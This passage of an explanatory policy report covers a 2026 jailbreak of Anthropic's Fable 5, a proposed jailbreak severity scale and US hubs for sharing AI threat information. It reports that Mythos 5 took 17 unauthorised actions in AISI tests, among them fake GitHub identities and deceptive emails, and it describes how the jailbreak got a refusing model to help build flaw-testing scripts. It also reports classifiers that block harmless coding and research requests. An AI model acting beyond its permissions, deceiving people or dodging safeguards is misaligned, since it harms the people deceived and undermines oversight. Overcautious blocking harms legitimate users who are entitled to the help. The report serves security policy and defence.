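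This explanation fits the identified flaws better than it fits the demonstration code. In its list of uses, Anthropic classes developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, and finding flaws that other models can also find as lower-risk. By type, the demonstration looks like a high-risk task, but Anthropic judged it by how much it adds to what attackers already have, and by that measure it looks low-risk.

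Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who has criticised NDAs, read the findings at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an excerpt Willison (2026) posted. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request but complied with another. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

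Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Someone who repairs software has to find the flaw, fix it and check the fix. She argued that no company could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Fortune (2026) reported that she considered the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Moussouris's account is the most detailed from outside the companies and the government. However, Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. If the government had evidence from other companies, as CNAS's account suggests, she may not have seen it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, which is good evidence that defenders valued the models. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the findings, so the letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak.

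Known and planted flaws are useful for testing whether a safeguard fails, because testers can check the model's answers. But these flaws don't show what else the technique could get the model to do. To find out, someone would have to use the technique to look for flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws and the demonstration in Amazon's report.

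### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a request to Fable 5 for research papers about jailbreaks triggered the safeguards. In July Moussouris published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

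If one attempt in a hundred still succeeds, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic adds that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help with an attack, and it looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. The new classifier was worth having if that finding was wrong, but otherwise it removed little danger and made the model less useful. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

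### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode had been so confused partly because companies and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale appeared at the start of July, and Mitchell (2026) reported on it on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

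An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
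- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, someone who already has the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

The assessor adds up the scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. But if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

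Here are two invented jailbreaks. The first gets a model to find several common kinds of software flaw, all of which free scanning software also finds. The second gets it to write expert-level attacks on many kinds of software. No other available tool can produce these attacks, and using them would have severe consequences. Both jailbreaks work at the first attempt and are already public.

| | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak |
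|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | Full marks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Full marks |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full marks |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The first jailbreak is just as public and easy to use as the second, but an attacker gains nothing from it.

If the finder of the second jailbreak had told only the model's maker, the jailbreak's discoverability score would be 0 and its total score would be lower. The total would rise again if the technique leaked. An intermediary that keeps a jailbreak secret therefore lowers the jailbreak's score, but the model's maker shouldn't treat the lower score as a reason to delay the fix, since someone else may find the same jailbreak.

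The second jailbreak would also fall to CJS-0 if a freely downloadable model could later write the same attacks. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By these rules, Anthropic's tests put Amazon's finding at CJS-0, however easy the technique was. If the technique could also uncover flaws that weaker models miss, its capability gain would be above 0 and the other three axes would count. The scale would have shown both sides that testing for such flaws could settle their argument, but the scale alone would not have settled it.

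### CVSS and the Forum's framework

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers fixed questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether they need a password or other privileges first, and how badly it affects the system's data and operation. The score comes with a short string of codes that records the answers, as Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* explains, so anyone can check how the assessor reached it.

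Splunk's *CVSS* gives the ranges for each rating. CJS uses nearly the same words:

| Rating | CVSS score | CJS level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | CJS-0 |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | CJS-1 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | CJS-2 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | CJS-3 |
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | CJS-4 |

The shared words can mislead because the two systems measure different things. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score reflects qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time, and separate metrics cover changing threats. Log4Shell can therefore keep its CVSS base score of 10.0 even though a jailbreak that finds it is now rated CJS-0. The flaw still endangers unpatched servers, but a model that finds it gives attackers nothing new because every scanner already detects it.

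In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style framework. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the framework grades jailbreaks by what they add to an attacker's capabilities, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation in CJS. Ferreira does not list discoverability, though the framework may account for it in another way.

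A scale from the Frontier Model Forum is more likely to become common than one from a single company, because the Forum's members include OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic and the partners Anthropic named for its own draft. Any scale that grades capability gain also needs an agreed baseline. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that common industry practices might help answer it.

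### Criticisms of severity scores

The baseline makes a jailbreak look less serious when other companies have weak safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found Grok 4.5 much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. If an attacker can easily get Grok to help with some kind of attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 gives the attacker nothing new, and an assessor who counts jailbroken Grok as an existing tool would rate it CJS-0. Grok's maker could make the same argument about a new Grok jailbreak by pointing to another weak model. Each company would have a low score and a reason to leave the flaw unfixed.

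Comparing a jailbroken model with existing tools is the right way to decide whether to withdraw it, since withdrawal achieves little if attackers can use another model just as well. The comparison is a poor guide to which flaws to fix, because the public becomes safer only if all the companies fix them. An assessor could publish two ratings, one for what the jailbroken model can do and another for how much that adds to what other tools can do. Log4Shell's different ratings under CVSS and CJS show why both are useful.

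Adding up the axis scores can also rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on the other three axes would total 13. One that gives experts a major new ability (4) against a single target (0), takes some skill to use (1) and remains secret (0) would total 5, although it might let someone shut down a power grid. Anthropic allows reviewers to raise a level in such cases, but the result then depends more on their judgment than on the arithmetic.

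Breadth in CJS counts the tasks a jailbreak unlocks, not the models it works on. CJS has no axis for reach across companies, which was CERT/CC's main worry about Inception. An older scoring system from 0DIN, the Mozilla business that buys jailbreaks, does include this reach, which 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calls the "blast radius". CNAS would also score depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or an agent on a long task. Depth matters more as companies let models act without supervision.

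Resilient Cyber objects that a score for the technique alone leaves out where people use the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Software teams had this problem with CVSS, which doesn't reflect whether a vulnerable machine is exposed to the internet or important to its owner. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to base the federal government's repair deadlines on CVSS, but now uses a decision procedure that includes factors like these.

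CVSS base scores also don't predict which flaws attackers will use. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and it can achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need data on how often attackers try each one. AI companies have this data in their logs, and an intermediary could collect the counts without seeing users' conversations.

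Resilient Cyber also doubts that the public will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. Anthropic wrote CJS straight after a dispute over its own product, and the scale's rule on capability gain favours Anthropic's side of that dispute. The rule can still be sensible, but somebody else should apply it. Resilient Cyber would prefer to develop jailbreak scores within AIVSS, a project at the software security non-profit OWASP that scores AI flaws more broadly. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased.

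Whoever owns the scale could test it before relying on it. Several assessors could score the same 50 jailbreaks without seeing one another's answers, as the Dutch police reviewers did with abuse images. If specialists at Anthropic, at Amazon and in government often differed by two levels, a single score would give officials false confidence.

### What a neutral assessor could have changed

A neutral assessor with an agreed procedure would have been most useful between Amazon's discovery and the directive of 12 June. Amazon could have sent it the written report and the exact technique, so nobody would have had to rely on an executive's telephone call or other verbal evidence. The assessor could have repeated the technique on Fable 5, given weaker models the same tasks, and then tested them all on flaws that were harder to find. If only Fable 5 had found the harder flaws, Anthropic would have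 had a strong reason to suspend the model voluntarily. If weaker models had found them too, officials could have asked for a fix and left Fable 5 online.

The assessor could also have suggested that Anthropic widen the safety margin of its classifiers for a few days during the assessment, to block more requests about software flaws. That would have annoyed some programmers but left Fable 5 available for everything else.

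CAISI already had most of the skills for such an assessment and had worked with Anthropic before the crisis. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and decide what to make public. Using existing agencies would be quicker than creating a new body. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, so its staff might have to contradict the secretary during a crisis. An independent assessor would be freer to do so, but it would need to arrange model access and secure computers in advance.

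Other decisions in June were political, and a technical assessment might not have changed them. An export control restricts access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was open only to vetted partners. Axios reported worry about Chinese access to Mythos, which would explain this better than a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards alone. If that worry was the main motive, a rating of CJS-0 would have made little difference.

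The government had also treated another company's jailbreak differently. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, but according to CNAS, the government first used export controls to restrict an AI model in the June directive. GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking, which could justify the difference. But the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, and Just Security described a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. This does not prove that hostility to Anthropic caused the directive. An assessor that applied the same tests to every company would make such a suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

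Even a sound assessment can be attacked on political grounds. After Moussouris disputed the government's view, the administration called her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios, even though she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Her position would have been stronger if Anthropic and the government had chosen her together before the dispute began.

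A severity score also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. CJS measures what attackers gain but has no axis for what defenders lose when a model goes offline. The security leaders' letter was mostly about that loss, which extended to other countries. Just Security notes that close American allies were already relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

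Weighing such losses is a job for elected officials, but they could do part of it before the next report arrives. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, on the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The government could publish the response it would normally make to each severity level, from a routine fix at CJS-1 to immediate restrictions at CJS-4. So far Anthropic has made a specific promise only about the most severe jailbreaks, saying it will begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms one. Officials could still withdraw a model over a minor jailbreak, but they would have to explain why they departed from the published schedule.

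## Government hubs for AI threat information in the United States

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, almost a year before the dispute over Fable 5, the Trump administration proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), a permanent place for AI companies and the government to exchange warnings. There is no public sign that the centre has opened. In July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle, a hub for software flaws that AI systems find. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed a third hub, which would handle classified information about AI and weapons.

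### How ISACs work

Organisations in an industry send warnings about attacks to their ISAC, which passes them on to the others. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, finance, water and health care all have ISACs. When a bank reports a new kind of attack, the ISAC's analysts can compare it with other reports and warn every member without naming the bank. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, discusses threats in a technical committee and special interest groups, and has separate forums for AI. ISACs for different industries exchange warnings through the National Council of ISACs.

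Members need to know how far they may pass on a warning. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that also appears in a playbook on AI security from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. Applied to a jailbreak, the labels might work like this:

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
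|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly | The full prompt of an unfixed jailbreak |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and clients, if they need to know | A rule for detecting the jailbreak |
| Green | The wider community of defenders | A general description of the method |
| Clear | Anyone | A notice that a fix is ready |

The labels are a convention and don't stop anyone from forwarding a message. Someone who receives a prompt labeled red isn't allowed to show it to the colleague who trains the classifier, so the sender has to know in advance who at each company will do the repair.

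A warning also achieves little if the recipient has nobody to act on it. Many local governments have fewer than five people working on security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, is taking part in the pilot, which uses OpenAI's technology to find flaws and decide which to fix first. These governments have had to take on more of their own defence since federal support for the centre changed.

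### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The Action Plan gave the job of creating the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would probably exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about dangers such as autonomous malware or flaws in AI models.

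On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel it needed a parallel group later. By August the Open Secure AI Alliance had drafted its own exchange for incidents involving AI agents.

The IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the government doesn't need a new centre. Attackers use AI as one tool among many, and nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or for customised malware. Existing ISACs look at all the threats to their members together and know which warnings matter in their industry. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI threats through trusted channels.

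The IT-ISAC has an interest in this question because a new centre could compete with it for members. But it makes a good argument about attacks that use AI, since a hospital has to block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, thought it was too early to be sure. He told CyberScoop that AI threats may turn out to be familiar ("phishing is still phishing") or different enough to need new ways of sharing information.

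The argument is weaker for flaws in the AI models themselves. A hospital can't fix a jailbreak in Claude, and sending the jailbreak prompt to hundreds of hospitals would mostly increase the risk of a leak. The prompt has to go to AI developers, six of which already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum. An AI-ISAC would therefore add the most if it admitted developers outside the Forum and gave them information that only the government has.

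### Gold Eagle and the flaws that AI finds

A report of an unpatched software flaw is a dangerous AI output too, because a reader may be able to use it to attack the software. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for such flaws in consultation with other departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

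Participation in the group is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It brings together AI developers, including some that release open models, and providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the national cyber director didn't specify which developers had joined.

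The law firm Steptoe lists the clearinghouse's tasks under the order, and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* adds some detail about how it works. Together they suggest this sequence:

1. The clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, so that participants don't all search the same code. They will use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.
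2. Outsiders report flaws they have found with AI through a platform that the government developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC.
3. The clearinghouse checks that the flaws are real and decides which ones need fixing first.
4. It coordinates the repairs and the distribution of patches.

The order in which Gold Eagle will tell people about a flaw is less clear. CERT/CC tells the vendor first and, by default, the public after 45 days. The White House announcement promises information to defenders in government and industry, but it mentions no publication deadline and no rule that software makers must hear of a flaw before government agencies do. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, but at launch the administration hadn't specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed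 Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

Little is public about Gold Eagle's results. The White House said in July that the programme had begun to take in and rank flaws, but did not say how many had been received or patched. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in August that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

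Deciding what to patch first could be very useful if AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. In an invented example, 1,000 serious flaws arrive each month and software makers can repair 600, so the backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 4,800 after a year. If 100 of the first month's flaws would let an attacker take over a machine remotely, good ranking gets all 100 fixed that month, while repairing flaws in random order fixes about 60. The backlog is the same size either way, and only faster repair would shrink it.

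### Hersman's proposal for classified threats

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a separate AI Threat Fusion Center to address the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because much of what the government knows about these threats is highly classified. A company that doesn't know who is trying to build a weapon, or what they lack, has to guess which questions its model should refuse.

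Information would flow in both directions:

| From AI companies | From the government |
|---|---|
| Suspicious patterns of use | Intelligence on how hostile groups seek weapons |
| High-risk prompts and answers | Assessments of the danger, to guide classifiers |
| Evidence of dangerous capabilities | Classified tests of the companies' models |
| Questions about information hazards | Advice on releasing data that could be misused |

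Companies would not hand over trade secrets or logs that identify users.

Few employees could see the classified material, because security clearances take a long time and are limited to US citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman would rely on a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for others on particular matters. The center would also write reports with a "tear line". The secret goes above the line, and the text below it has a lower classification so that more people can read it. For example, above the line the center might explain how spies learned that a group lacks a certain laboratory skill, and below it only ask companies to watch for questions about that skill.

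The list of risk indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier served a similar purpose for one company and one kind of weapon. A permanent center could write such lists for every major developer. Hersman would start with biology, where AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a 2025 benchmark. She notes that the benchmark measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

Hersman models her center on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from several intelligence agencies under rules that protect Americans' privacy. IAPS's *After Mythos* would instead make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the government's hub for AI risk information, working with CAISI. An earlier IAPS proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, also centers on a clearinghouse for evidence of dangerous abilities. Hersman's version adds secure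 computers, cleared staff and a way to send secrets back to the companies, without which companies would report to the government but learn little from it.

She also wants firewalls to prevent regulators and police from using shared information to punish companies. These would be hard to maintain, because officials would be reckless to do nothing if a company reported that its unreleased model gives sound advice on making a virus more contagious. A firewall could let them delay the release but forbid them to fine the company or cancel its contracts because of its own report. Even then, a protective measure can look like a punishment. The June export controls may have protected the public, but they also took Anthropic's newest product off the market.

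Classification could also hinder a fix. If the center added intelligence to a company's finding and classified the result, the engineers who had to repair the model might not be allowed to read it. Hersman proposes lowering the classification of material on a fixed schedule, but a jailbreak needs to be fixed within days. The center should therefore leave the company's original report unclassified wherever the law permits.

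### Legal protection for companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from antitrust and other liability when they exchange information about cyberattacks, and exempts what they share from disclosure requirements, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies may still share information when the law lapses, but the protections don't cover new activity.

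Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in October and November 2025, and again for three days around the start of February 2026. After several short extensions, it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a free-speech provision barring officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

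People disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. In a letter of 1 November, 35 business groups argued that defenders can share quickly only if they are sure of the law. Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share threat data, told Roll Call he hadn't seen much change in sharing. Both may be right, because a company's lawyers may tolerate a short gap in legal protection for an existing exchange but hesitate to approve a new exchange for AI if its protection could disappear within weeks.

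It is also unclear how far the act covers AI findings. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The act predates generative AI. Its definition of a threat indicator includes "a method of defeating a security control", which might cover some jailbreaks. But the act concerns attacks on computer systems, and getting a weapon recipe out of a chatbot may not count as such an attack.

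Export controls make findings about weapons even riskier to share. Hersman warns that a company that passes on controlled information can face civil penalties and criminal liability, so its lawyers may decide it is safer to say nothing. Companies may therefore have the least protection when sharing the findings that officials most need to see. On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed the related problem of how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report flaws and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, mentions no new protection.

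### The risks of a government intermediary

Unlike an industry body, a government can clear people to read classified information, protect companies from lawsuits and order someone to act. Days after the June executive order, CISA gave federal agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. Gold Eagle can't give such orders to private companies, but Congress could require them by law to repair certain flaws.

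The government can also use dangerous findings for its own purposes. The NSA, one of the agencies behind Gold Eagle, defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and unpatched flaws make breaking in easier. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations using an attack tool that, according to Microsoft, was stolen from the NSA. There is no evidence that the agency keeps flaws reported to Gold Eagle for its own attacks. Still, a European software maker could have the same worry about Gold Eagle that American companies have about China's rules on reporting flaws. A published rule that the software's maker is always told first would reassure outsiders, particularly if an independent auditor checked when each maker was told.

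On 4 August the administration presented leading AI companies with a voluntary framework under which they can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. It doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). One of Nolan's sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that help determine which models it covers. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

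Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to hide its abilities, and publishing a list of the abilities that officials fear most would draw dangerous attention to them. But neither reason justifies withholding the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to the most powerful models. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval, and they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that the public can question its decisions.

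Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more open about its own work, although it tests models and isn't a clearinghouse. Nolan reports that during AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included creating fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the episode was embarrassing for AISI as well as for the developers. It still published the number of actions and the kinds of behaviour involved.

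AISI can't ban a model, so a company risks less by showing AISI a weakness, but AISI also can't force the company to fix it. The American government could keep its stronger powers and still publish more. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners and federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards. The centres' staff could examine the classified tests without making the questions public.
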